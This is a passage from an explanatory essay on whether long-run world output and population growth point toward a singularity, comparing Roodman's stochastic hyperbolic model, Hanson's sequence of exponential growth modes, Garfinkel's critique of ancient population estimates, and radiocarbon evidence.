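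AI Impacts also calculated when someone extrapolating at various times in the past would have predicted infinite output. Growth between 1 and 500 CE pointed to a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 to about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 to the later twentieth century. This is the same sort of evidence as the remark about Charlemagne, but with dates given. Over nearly two thousand years, the projected date stayed within a range of about four centuries. Growth then fell substantially behind the trend during the twentieth century.

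Christiano's list of doubling times implies a higher B. Over the first eight doublings, up to 1975, each took on average 55% as long as the one before, which corresponds to a B of about 0.87. Including the ninth, which was slower than the eighth, lowers B to 0.7, a large change from one observation at the end of a short list.

*Hyperbolic growth* argues that the acceleration was gradual. If history is measured in doublings of output instead of years, about half of it falls in the periods of rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so fast and slow acceleration are both common. Christiano imagines a forecaster in 10,000 BCE who sees output doubling every 4,000 years and predicts great changes within a few doublings. Three doublings at that pace would take 12,000 years, which is roughly how long it took for industrialisation to arrive.

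He applies the same reasoning to the present. Growth has slowed since the 1970s, but he would still bet that doubling times will eventually shrink again, from 20 years to 10, 5, 2 and 1. He has little idea whether this sequence will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A reader replied that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. Before then, the reader argued, growth had always been faster after three doublings, apart from brief fluctuations.

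### How shocks compound

Roodman put randomness into the growth equation itself. Earlier fits had handled it in one of two ways, and he found neither satisfactory.

If an economy's growth rate depends on its size, shocks have lasting effects. When a plague cuts output by 20% and B is 0.55, the growth rate falls by 12%, and the economy drops further behind the path it would have followed. An early invention has the opposite effect and can bring everything after it forward by centuries. Fitting a curve to dates, as von Foerster and colleagues did, misses these effects because it treats history as a fixed path with some scatter around it, so a plague puts one observation below the path and the next should be back on it.

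Kremer's regression is better in this respect, because it starts each interval from the actual population. But it adds a single error to the interval's average growth, whether the interval lasts ten years or five thousand. Roodman shows that this is inconsistent. Suppose the regression equation is exactly right for five-year steps. A shock in the first step changes the size of the economy, which changes growth in the second. Two steps therefore do not combine into a ten-year equation of the same form with an ordinary error. The true distribution over a long interval probably has a fatter tail than the regression assumes, because a positive shock raises later growth.

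Kremer's own results show a sign of this problem. When he kept only evenly spaced observations, nearly all 200 years apart, the slope was 1.11, more than twice the usual figure. He explained that growth speeds up during a long interval, so the population at the start understates the forces at work later. He dealt with this by checking that other methods gave similar answers. Roodman wanted a model in which the spacing of observations makes no difference.

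### The stochastic equation

The mathematics that Roodman needed is stochastic calculus, which describes change in continuous time under a constant stream of small random shocks. Financial economists use it to price options. His equation is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is output, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The first term is the growth equation multiplied by output. It represents society reinvesting part of what it produces, with a return that rises with output if B is positive. The second term is growth or decay at a constant rate δ. A negative δ represents depreciation, such as collapsed buildings and forgotten skills. If s is zero, expected growth is exponential, so the equation includes the rival hypothesis as a special case.

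The last term, which contains dW, represents chance. dW is a random shock, drawn afresh at every instant. Over one year these shocks add up to a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and over a hundred years the standard deviation is 10. The parameter σ scales them. Each shock changes Y, which then affects both growth and the size of the next shock, so the equation accounts for compounding. It applies equally to a month or a millennium. A computer can run it many times from the same starting point to produce alternative histories. Roodman imagines that in the histories where output takes off early, the wheel was invented a thousand years sooner.

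Roodman chose the square root because it makes the equation solvable. The solution follows Y^(−B) instead of Y. Without shocks or depreciation, Y^(−B) falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity. With shocks added, it drifts towards zero along a jagged path. The mathematician William Feller worked out the probabilities for such paths in 1951, which gives an exact formula for the probability of any later level of output, given the present one.

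That formula lets Roodman fit the model by maximum likelihood. He starts with trial values of s, B, δ and σ. The formula then gives the probability of the output figure for 5000 BCE given the one for 10,000 BCE, then of the figure for 4000 BCE given the one for 5000 BCE, and so on to 2019. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the entire record under the trial values. A computer adjusts the values until that probability is as high as possible. Older observations get less weight, based on the HYDE error ranges.

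A solution also has to specify whether a path that reaches infinity stays there for good or returns to finite output. Roodman fitted both versions and kept the first, under which the actual record was more probable. This is why his model allows explosions.

Roodman compared his maximum-likelihood method with Kremer's kind of regression by generating 10,000 artificial histories in which the true B was 0.552. He sampled each history at 36 points, spaced like the real data, and applied both methods. The maximum-likelihood estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. The regression estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were slightly too high on average. With that spread, a regression estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 when the true B is 0.55.

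The simulation generated its histories from Roodman's own equation, and he says theory guaranteed which method would win. It measures how much precision his method gains if world output follows that equation, but it does not test whether output does.

### The preferred estimate

Roodman's preferred sample has 35 observations of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He left out earlier dates because the figures are so conjectural and because ideas presumably spread differently before people had language. After 1950 he kept one observation per decade, plus 2019. He suspected that annual data would make growth look less responsive to the size of the economy than it is, because output strays from its trend during booms and slumps and then returns.

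The estimate of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049, which gives F a 95% range of roughly 2.9 to 4.6. Depreciation is estimated at 0.003% a year, with a standard error several times larger, so it may well be zero. Roodman's other samples of GWP put B between 0.43 and 0.63. The same method applied to population gives 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03.

| Estimate | Data | B | F | Date of infinity |
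|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, time of Christ to 1958 | 1.01 | 2.0 | 2026 |
| Kremer, weighted, to the 1960s | Population since 1 million BCE | 1.22 | 1.8 | not estimated |
| Kremer, weighted, to the 1980s | Population since 1 million BCE | 1.03 | 2.0 | not estimated |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population, year 0 to 1998 | 0.53 | 3.7 | 2078 |
| AI Impacts | De Long's output series | 0.5 to 0.75 | 2.5 to 4 | no single date |
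| Christiano's list | De Long's output series, year 0 to 1975 | 0.87 | 2.2 | no single date |
| Roodman, preferred | GWP, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 2047 |

All of these values are positive and so imply a singularity, but they differ in how much output has to rise for growth to become twice as fast. Under one value it has to rise by less than a factor of 2, and under another by a factor of 4.

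Under Roodman's model, exponential growth is clearly a poor description of the whole period. When he forced s to be zero, the fit worsened by more than chance could credibly explain. But this only tests a single constant growth rate over 12,000 years, which hardly anyone believes in, and does not compare the accelerating curve with a sequence of different constant rates.

Starting from output in 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach infinity by 2047. The 95% range for this median is 16 years either way, which covers uncertainty about the parameters but not about the equation itself. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable, but in the model the probability that output never reaches infinity is still only about 1 in 10^69.

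### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman does not treat 2047 as a forecast. He compares his approach to the advice of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who recommended checking any prediction based on the details of a case against the record of similar cases. Here, the details suggest that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up. Roodman wants the long record, which suggests that growth rates change a great deal, to reduce confidence in that prediction without replacing it.

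He takes the infinity as a sign that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. Output might rise enormously, with artificial intelligence the cause he considers likeliest, or it might collapse. He simulated an economy with several inputs, including a stock of natural resources that production uses up and that renews itself slowly. Output accelerated much as it has in history, then fell to almost nothing once the take-off had exhausted the resources. He hopes this is unrealistic, not least because people in the simulation never change their behaviour. He uses the simulation to show that a model can reproduce the historical acceleration without ending in infinity.

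A forecast of instability is easier to defend than a forecast of a specific date, but it is vaguer because it is compatible with explosive growth, a collapse or a long pause.

### Where the model fits badly

Roodman ran the fitted model 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. He calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history that he has seen. The test is easier to pass than it sounds because the simulated histories vary enormously, and easier still because the model was fitted to the same record. In a sample of twenty simulated histories, one reaches infinite output before 3000 BCE, while others have not reached it by 5000 CE.

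A stricter test finds the percentile at which each observation falls in the distribution that the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be unrelated to the one before. The preferred fit passes the first part, although 35 observations are too few to reveal anything but a large failure. It fails the second part (p = 0.007) because high percentiles cluster together, as do low ones.

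Roodman then repeated the test using only the data from before each date. When the model is fitted to the record up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predicted distribution. The observations for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included earlier industrial growth. If the model were correct, the probability of three such results in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The observations after 1960 fall at low percentiles, and he singles out the four since 1990 as evidence that growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest.

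The table shows by how much the preferred estimates miss actual growth. For each period, it compares the average growth they imply, starting each time from actual output, with the growth that occurred.

| Period | Growth implied by the preferred fit (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
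| 1950–1960 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Output grew three times as fast as the equation implies between 1870 and 1913, and about three times as fast in the 1950s. Since the 1960s the implied rate has tripled while the actual rate has fallen. The two crossed around 1980, and by the 2010s actual growth was little more than half the implied rate. A single curve can pass through the middle of these data and still miss the pattern, because it is too low for a century and then too high.

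The random part of the model also fits recent decades poorly. The square root that makes the equation solvable also makes percentage shocks larger as the economy grows. At the preferred estimates, the typical one-year shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019, but actual yearly growth since 1950 has stayed between about −1% and 7%. Roodman warns that the fixed form of the random term may misstate the role of chance in economic history. The large modern shocks also make the misses above look less unlikely than they would in a model with realistic shocks, since a decade of growth at 3.6% instead of 6.4% is unremarkable if output can easily move by 10% in a year.

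## The case for a series of exponential eras

Roodman's equation underestimates growth for a century and then overestimates it. Such errors would arise if growth had jumped from one steady rate to a higher one, because a smooth curve would be too low just after the jump and too high later. The second main reading of the record is that growth was exponential for long stretches and accelerated in a few jumps between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) turned this reading into a model. Hanson revised the paper several times after 1998, and the detailed figures below come from the May 2000 draft.

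### Hanson's model

Hanson fitted 54 figures for world output, from 2 million BCE to 2000. They are De Long's, with the allowance for new goods, except that Hanson replaced the population figures from before 10,000 BCE with two more recent estimates. The simpler version of his model adds up several exponentials:

output = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term is a "growth mode" with its own size A at the starting date and its own doubling time D. The faster-growing terms start out much smaller than the slower ones. When a faster term overtakes the rest, the total's growth rate rises to that term's rate and stays there until a still faster term catches up.

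Hanson needed four exponential terms but could name only three: hunting, farming and industry. The other term, labelled "??" in his table, doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 to 1903. It seems to be needed only because industrialisation was more gradual than a plain sum of exponentials allows.

His second version, which he prefers, drops the unnamed term and combines the other three with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

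C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, C is the plain sum of x and y. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, and the weight on y is y^a / (x^a + y^a). The weight moves to the faster-growing term quickly if a is large, but takes centuries to do so if a is close to zero. Hanson first combines hunting with farming, then adds industry to the result. The fitted a is 2.4 for the transition to farming, which was sharp, and 0.094 for the transition to industry, which was very slow. He explains the difference by saying that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming released workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming.

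| Version | Mode | Doubling time (years) | Largest term from | Growth compared with previous mode | Rise in output in this era |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four modes, added | Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BCE | – | 420-fold |
| | Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 267 times | 180-fold |
| | Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 15 times | 9-fold |
| | Industry | 15 | 1903 | 4 times | 79-fold so far |
| Three modes, combined | Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | – | 480-fold |
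| | Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 246 times | 190-fold |
| | Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 144 times | 590-fold so far |

Both versions have eight adjustable numbers. The first has four sizes and four doubling times; the second has three of each and two values of *a*. The average error is 1.8% for the first and 1.7% for the second. The best hyperbola Hanson could fit had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

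Hanson also refitted both versions to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the next hundred years with the actual 37-fold rise in output. The four-mode version forecast a 35-fold rise. The three-mode version forecast a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the arrival of industry at 2060 instead of 2020. The four-mode forecast is impressive, but Hanson chose four modes after seeing the whole record, including the twentieth century.

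### What happens to F

Within an era, B is 0, so the growth rate stays constant as output rises. The growth rate then jumps when the next era begins. Someone who didn't know about the eras could still draw a single curve through all of them, and that curve's B can be calculated from Hanson's figures.

In the three-mode version, output doubled 8.9 times between the start of hunting and the start of farming, and the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. B is the number of growth-rate doublings divided by the number of output doublings, which is 0.89 here. From farming to industry, B is 7.2 divided by 7.6, or 0.95. Over both steps together, B is 0.92 and F is 2.1, which is close to strictly hyperbolic growth. The four-mode version gives a B of 0.72 and an F of 2.6 because its last mode is slower.

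Measuring from the first observation to the last gives a lower B. Output doubled nearly 26 times between 2 million BCE and 2000, while its doubling time fell from 224,000 years to about 15, or just under 14 halvings. That makes B 0.54 and F 3.6. B is lower because the record covers three eras of growth but only two jumps, and it almost exactly matches Roodman's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, since Roodman used other output figures and started in 10,000 BCE, but it means that a B of about 0.55 is not in itself evidence against eras.

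The three-mode version has an odd feature that the word "era" hides. With a = 0.094, the weight on industry takes about 430 years to go from 10% to 90%, from roughly 1806 to 2234. So in the version Hanson prefers, the last two centuries are a long transition in which growth keeps speeding up, and the world has yet to see the industrial era proper. F can then be calculated from his fitted values for each century:

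| Period | Growth rate at start and end (% a year) | Rise in output | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1800 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 |
| 1800–1900 | 1.1 to 2.6 | 5.7-fold | 4.3 |
| 1900–2000 | 2.6 to 5.1 | 40-fold | 45 |

F rises 25-fold in three centuries, as it must if growth is approaching a constant rate. Under a single growth equation, F would be the same in every row.

Growth since Hanson wrote is a small test of both models. His three-mode values imply that output would rise 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, and his four-mode values imply 2.4-fold. Output in Roodman's series doubled, but Hanson's data include an allowance for new goods. If that allowance kept growing as it did from 1950 to 2000, the comparable figure is about 2.3, which is close to the four-mode value and below the three-mode one. Roodman's equation implies about a 2.9-fold rise, compared with the doubling in his series,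 even though he fitted it to data that included those years.

### The next era

Hanson's projection assumes that the next jump in the growth rate will resemble earlier ones. His preferred version includes only two earlier jumps, so he adds a third from before human history. The brains of the largest-brained animals doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew about 150 times faster. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by the speedup at each of the three jumps gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next era. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". At 2.3 weeks, output would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year.

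The precision comes from three ratios that happen to be similar. One compares an economy with brain sizes, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable. Another depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, a pace the world economy has never reached. Hanson notes in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the observed doubling time of about 15 years makes industry 60 times faster than farming, not 150. Another 60-fold jump from 15 years would give a doubling time of three months. In the four-mode version, the possible doubling times range from less than three weeks to four years.

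The timing of the next transition is even less certain. If each era raises output by a similar factor, the three-mode version gives a date of 1976 or 1996, based on the two human eras. If each mode instead goes through a similar number of its own doublings, the date is 2067 or 2075. Using brain growth as the guide gives 2072 or 2120. The four-mode dates range from 1963 to 2162.

Hanson's forecast has also changed between versions. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years, possibly within the next 50 years or so. By December 2000 Hanson expected a doubling time of days, and wrote that the record "weakly suggests" this within a century. His later blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a doubling time of a month or less. The historical record hardly changed between these dates, so the spread gives some idea of how much the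 forecast depends on the details of the fit. *A note on historical economic growth* objects, more basically, that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern.

### Parameters and priors

In the discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano raised two objections to the eras. The first was that three exponentials have twice as many parameters as Roodman's equation, so they should fit much better whether or not the model is true.

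This is partly a point about prior probability, meaning how likely a hypothesis is before anyone looks at the data. If you give eras and smooth acceleration a 50% chance each, you have to spread the first 50% over every combination of the eight numbers in Hanson's model, and the second over combinations of only three or four numbers. Any particular history made of eras therefore starts with a much lower probability than any particular smooth one. The best-fitting set of eras has to fit well enough to make up for that.

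Hanson's series of exponential eras improves on the hyperbola he fitted by enough to justify its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule of thumb for comparing models, adds a penalty for each extra parameter equal to the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 4 points here. Hanson's model has about five more parameters than the hyperbola, so its penalty is about 20 points larger. But it reduces the typical error from 10% to 1.8% over 54 observations, which improves its score by about 185 points.

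That calculation favors Hanson's model in two ways. It assumes independent errors, but the model's errors come in waves of 500 to 1,500 years. It also compares the model with a hyperbola, a fixed path that cannot adjust to lasting shocks, whereas a curve with eight free parameters, such as Hanson's, often can. Roodman's stochastic equation allows for such shocks, so it would be a fairer comparison. But Hanson's model has no random term and therefore assigns no probability to the record, so the two models cannot be compared by how probable they make it.

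Christiano's second objection is that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, and those are the only data Garfinkel considers at all reliable. Hanson's results support this objection for a plain sum of exponentials. He added a fourth term because the fit with three was visibly much worse. Either of his fixes adds two parameters, both of which describe the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel, who leans towards a single slow step around the Industrial Revolution, replied that a transition shouldn't be expected to look like the sum of two exponentials, especially for the whole world, because industry spread from country to country at different speeds. He added that most population figures before 1800 are guesses, and that American crops such as potatoes and maize gave the Old World a one-off boost. These are reasonable explanations for a bad fit, but they also make the theory harder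 to test, because almost any path between two steady growth rates would then be consistent with it.

The two also disagreed about why anyone would consider three eras. Christiano thinks people do so because of the traditional story of two great revolutions, and that someone who distrusts guesses about ancient populations should distrust this story too. Garfinkel called the point fair, but he thinks the three kinds of society grow in very different ways. Nomadic people cannot accumulate much capital, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants.

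Christiano accepts that the change from foraging to farming could have been a real break. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow. If farmed food increases steadily from a small base, total growth speeds up when farmed food overtakes foraged food, as Hanson's sum describes. Christiano finds a sudden break less plausible for the Industrial Revolution because it has so many possible explanations, including energy, education, institutions and attitudes to commerce. If many separate things raise growth and each changes at its own time, the total should accelerate gradually. Garfinkel replied that these things did change within the same few centuries, even if nobody has a satisfying account of why.

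### Whether chance could produce the eras

A random process that accelerates smoothly on average can still produce what look like eras. Shocks compound in Roodman's equation, so a run of bad ones produces a long flat stretch and a run of good ones looks like a revolution. Christiano reports fitting curves to simulated histories from several models of this kind. Two unrelated curves spliced together often fitted well, even though the underlying process had no breaks. He thinks the regional population records that Garfinkel examined look like ordinary samples from such a process.

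He gives no figures for these simulations, but the reasoning is sound, and it weakens the argument for eras based on how the data look. A good fit with a few exponentials is evidence for eras only if smooth random growth would rarely produce data that they fit as well.

Roodman designed his model partly to test whether the apparent episodes could be noise around a simple trend. He says that within his model they could not, because the surprises were too large and too close together. He now finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. However, his test rejects only noise that is independent from one period to the next. Institutions last, whether good or bad, so one slow century is likely to follow another even without distinct eras. A model with a smooth trend and persistent shocks might therefore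 pass the test that Roodman's model failed.

Archaeological evidence has not settled the matter either. *Testing My Growth Model* cites stone-tipped spears in South Africa that are 200,000 years older than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. Hanson takes these finds as support because he expects growth to have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. But a single accelerating trend would also produce a gradual build-up. Such a build-up fits Hanson's own estimates less well, since an *a* of 2.4 puts most of the change to farming within about 2,400 years.

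Even if there were distinct eras, growth within them may not have been exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. The amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, but between those dates the percentage growth rate falls. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that professional forecasts fit the same pattern. The additive pattern does not carry over directly to GWP, which also grows with population and capital.

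### What would start a new era

Roodman's main theoretical objection is that he has seen no simple theory of episodes, meaning a few equations that produce jumps from the present state of the economy. A sum of exponentials does satisfy a set of equations, one for each mode, but they imply that every later revolution was already under way among our ancestors 2 million years ago and only needed time to become visible. This is hard to take literally, because in the four-mode version the farming economy of 2 million BCE would have been smaller than the hunting economy by a factor of about 10^700, at a time when Hanson puts the human population at around ten thousand.

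Hanson offers a better interpretation. A faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or each economy may have some chance of discovering the next mode, and a larger one gets more chances. Either way, the growth rate depends on output, but it rises in steps instead of along a smooth curve. Garfinkel points out that economists have written formal models with such a step, for example one in which industry overtakes farming once technology is good enough. These models answer part of Roodman's objection, but a model of one transition doesn't explain why the next one would be of similar size.

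For the newest growth mode, the industrial era, Hanson looked for activities that grew at its pace before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He tentatively suggests that specialists exchanging knowledge drive growth in the industrial era.

Roodman's other objection is that a series of exponential eras does not avoid the singularity. Suppose, as in one of Hanson's calculations, that the industrial era lasts 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each, or 48 years, and that every later era has the same number of doublings but grows 144 times faster than the one before. The next era lasts four months and the one after it less than a day. Leaving aside the time transitions take, infinitely many eras fit into the four months or so after the industrial era ends, because doubling times shrink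 as they do in hyperbolic growth, but in larger steps.

Hanson does not expect the series to continue forever. In his view, even a mode that doubled output only every two years would reach physical limits within a few decades. A series of eras still allows a long period of steady growth with no imminent jump, which a fixed F does not. Reasoning from these eras, Garfinkel notes that the growth rate has jumped twice and asks how likely it is to jump at least once more. He puts the probability above 50%, but below what the hyperbolic curve implies.

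## The case that the record before 1500 shows no trend

Hanson and Roodman disagree about how growth accelerated, but both fit their models to ancient figures that are mostly guesses. In his 2020 review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel looked for signs of acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, when a long-standing trend would have to appear. He concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is "approximately nothing to suggest" that this rise continued an older trend. He thinks early growth rates are too poorly known to tell whether growth was steady or accelerating.

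### Fitting the early figures on their own

Some of the oldest figures have almost no evidence behind them. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. As Kremer noted, random errors in such tables would tend to hide a link between population and growth. Biased errors, however, could create a false one. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, found that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population's size from their view of its economy. A regression on such figures may therefore partly reflect the compilers' own theory of economic history.

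McEvedy and Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE. If they rounded both figures to the nearest million, the growth rate between those dates could have been anywhere from zero to twice what the figures imply.

Garfinkel also took the population figures at face value and fitted the growth equation to them, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one observation at a time. The exponent did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750, although it was significantly less than 1. With data ending in 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

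When he weighted each interval by its length, the exponent was significantly positive for most end dates, but mostly because of a single interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that interval, the exponent was again significant only once the data extended to about the Industrial Revolution. From 5000 BCE to a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential curve also fitted the data better than a strictly hyperbolic one.

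These results are weak evidence against a trend. An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 is consistent with considerable acceleration, and Roodman's simulations showed that such regressions are imprecise even when they include the modern data.

Even when the equation is fitted to the whole record, a positive exponent B may mean only that the growth rate rose once and stayed high. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that does not grow before 1700 and grows by 2% a year afterwards. A regression on that history gives a significantly positive B, although the size of the population had no effect on its growth.

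Roodman thought this criticism of Kremer went too far, because Kremer had checked whether his model's errors were independent of one another. A wrong model usually leaves errors that run in the same direction for long stretches. This is a good defence of Kremer's procedure, but it is weaker support for the single trend, because Roodman's own preferred fit failed a similar test.

### How much depends on the figure for 1 CE

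Three population estimates are enough to show how fragile the early acceleration is. McEvedy and Jones put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population grew by 0.037% a year up to 1 CE and by 0.061% a year from then to 1500, an increase of almost two-thirds in the growth rate. Roodman's table gives nearly the same result, with 168 million for 1 CE and about 438 million for 1500.

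If the true figure for 1 CE were one and a half times as high, at 255 million, growth would be 0.042% a year before 1 CE and 0.034% after it, a slowdown instead of an acceleration. The table adds two more possible figures and gives the B of the smooth growth curve that passes through all three population figures.

| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE (% a year) | Growth, 1 CE to 1500 (% a year) | B |
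|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.029 | 0.116 | 0.56 |
| 170 | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.20 |
| 231 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 255 | 0.042 | 0.034 | −0.09 |

An error of 36% is enough to remove the acceleration completely. The figure of 231 million is also almost exactly HYDE's estimate for 1 CE, which has an error range of ±75%. (HYDE's figures for other dates differ from McEvedy and Jones's as well, so this does not mean that HYDE has no acceleration.)

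Even the usual figure of 170 million people in 1 CE implies a B of only 0.20, so population would have to rise 32-fold for its growth rate to double. A B of 0.56, which Roodman estimated for population, would require about 75 million people in 1 CE, less than half the usual figure. These three dates therefore give his estimate little support, though they don't refute it, because shocks could have pushed population off the smooth curve.

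The acceleration also depends on where the first period begins. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, population hardly grows between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and then grows by 0.07% a year until 1 CE. Growth of 0.061% a year after 1 CE is slower than that, and looks like an acceleration only because the average for the earlier period includes those first 5,000 years.

Recent compilations of the same kind of data disagree about when growth changed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), which uses 206 estimates, reports that growth became about 4.5 times faster after roughly 5500 BCE and that population later stayed near 200 million for more than five centuries around Roman times. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits a single exponential, with growth of about 0.036% a year, to the whole period from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. The forum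 post *The lost millennium* points out that population stalls between 200 and 500 CE in McEvedy and Jones's figures but not in HYDE's.

*Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska, 2025) finds that the growth rate changed almost linearly with population from about 700 CE until 1968. If that is right, the trend began well before 1500, but the paper's figures for the Middle Ages come from collections of the same sort of estimates.

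### What radiocarbon dates show

Archaeologists can estimate changes in population without these tables by radiocarbon dating charcoal and bone. Living plants and animals take in carbon, a tiny share of which is radioactive carbon-14. After they die, the carbon-14 decays at a known rate, so the amount left in a sample indicates its age. The share of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so archaeologists use a calibration curve to turn each measurement into probabilities for different calendar years. They then add up the probabilities for thousands of samples. If more people leave more material behind, the total for each year indicates the relative size of the population.

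Old material is more likely to have rotted or washed away, which makes early populations look too small. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2015), correct for this by dividing the total for t years ago by a quantity proportional to (t + 2,176)^(−1.39). By this formula, less than half as much datable material would survive from a population 12,000 years ago as from an equally large one 6,000 years ago.

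Zahid and colleagues applied the method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Studies of Europe, where people were farming or taking up farming, and of Australia gave similar rates. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise the long-term growth rate.

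At 0.041% a year, a population grows about 18-fold in 7,000 years. With a B of 0.56, its growth rate should have risen about fivefold over that time, which would bend the curve noticeably. Zahid and colleagues instead describe steady exponential growth with swings around it. This is only moderate evidence against a single accelerating trend, because they did not fit an accelerating curve and their data cover two American states, while Roodman's equation describes the whole world. Their series also levels off and then declines between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago. A series for all of North America continues until 800 years ago without a clear change in growth, but its estimated rate of 0.05%, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points, is uncertain enough that growth could have accelerated substantially.

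The population cannot always have grown at this steady rate. Zahid and colleagues calculate that if it had grown at 0.04% a year to reach a billion in 1800, there would have been only a few people about 50,000 years ago, when there were certainly more. Average growth before the present warm period, which began about 12,000 years ago, must therefore have been slower.

A constant rate this low also needs an explanation. They calculate that 4.11 births per woman would sustain growth of 0.04% a year, and that 4.15 would double that rate. Something must have kept births and deaths very close to balance for thousands of years, and they suggest it was the global climate or human biology.

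A low average growth rate can also hide short bursts of fast growth. A population that grows by 1% a year for 250 years and then not at all for 4,750 years has averaged 0.05% a year. Most of the radiocarbon graphs that Garfinkel examined look more like this than like a steady climb, with large, brief spikes that archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. Many of the spikes are followed by a plateau or a decline. Over the few thousand years around a spike, average growth is about as fast as the standard estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. If these graphs are right, populations had already grown that fast in earlier periods. Garfinkel worked from published graphs and summary statistics and did not analyse the underlying dates.

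*A model of long-term population growth* (2024) suggests how farming could produce a burst of population growth without changing the long-run rate. Farming let a region feed more people, so births exceeded deaths. The two moved back towards balance within a few centuries, leaving a larger population that no longer grew faster than before.

*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024) describes similar bursts among both farmers and hunter-gatherers, in waves that lasted 365 years on average. The growth rate rose with population early in a wave and fell later. A positive B would produce the rise but not the fall. Freeman, Robinson and colleagues describe a similar pattern over longer periods in *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (2024). In their account, innovations support thousands of years of growth, then reach their limits and often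 leave people vulnerable to large recessions.

The climate may have caused some of the swings. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) reports growth cycles on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, which often coincided with changes in solar activity. If outside events caused many of the bursts of growth, a burst that came late in the record by chance could be mistaken for an effect of population size.

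### How radiocarbon dates can mislead

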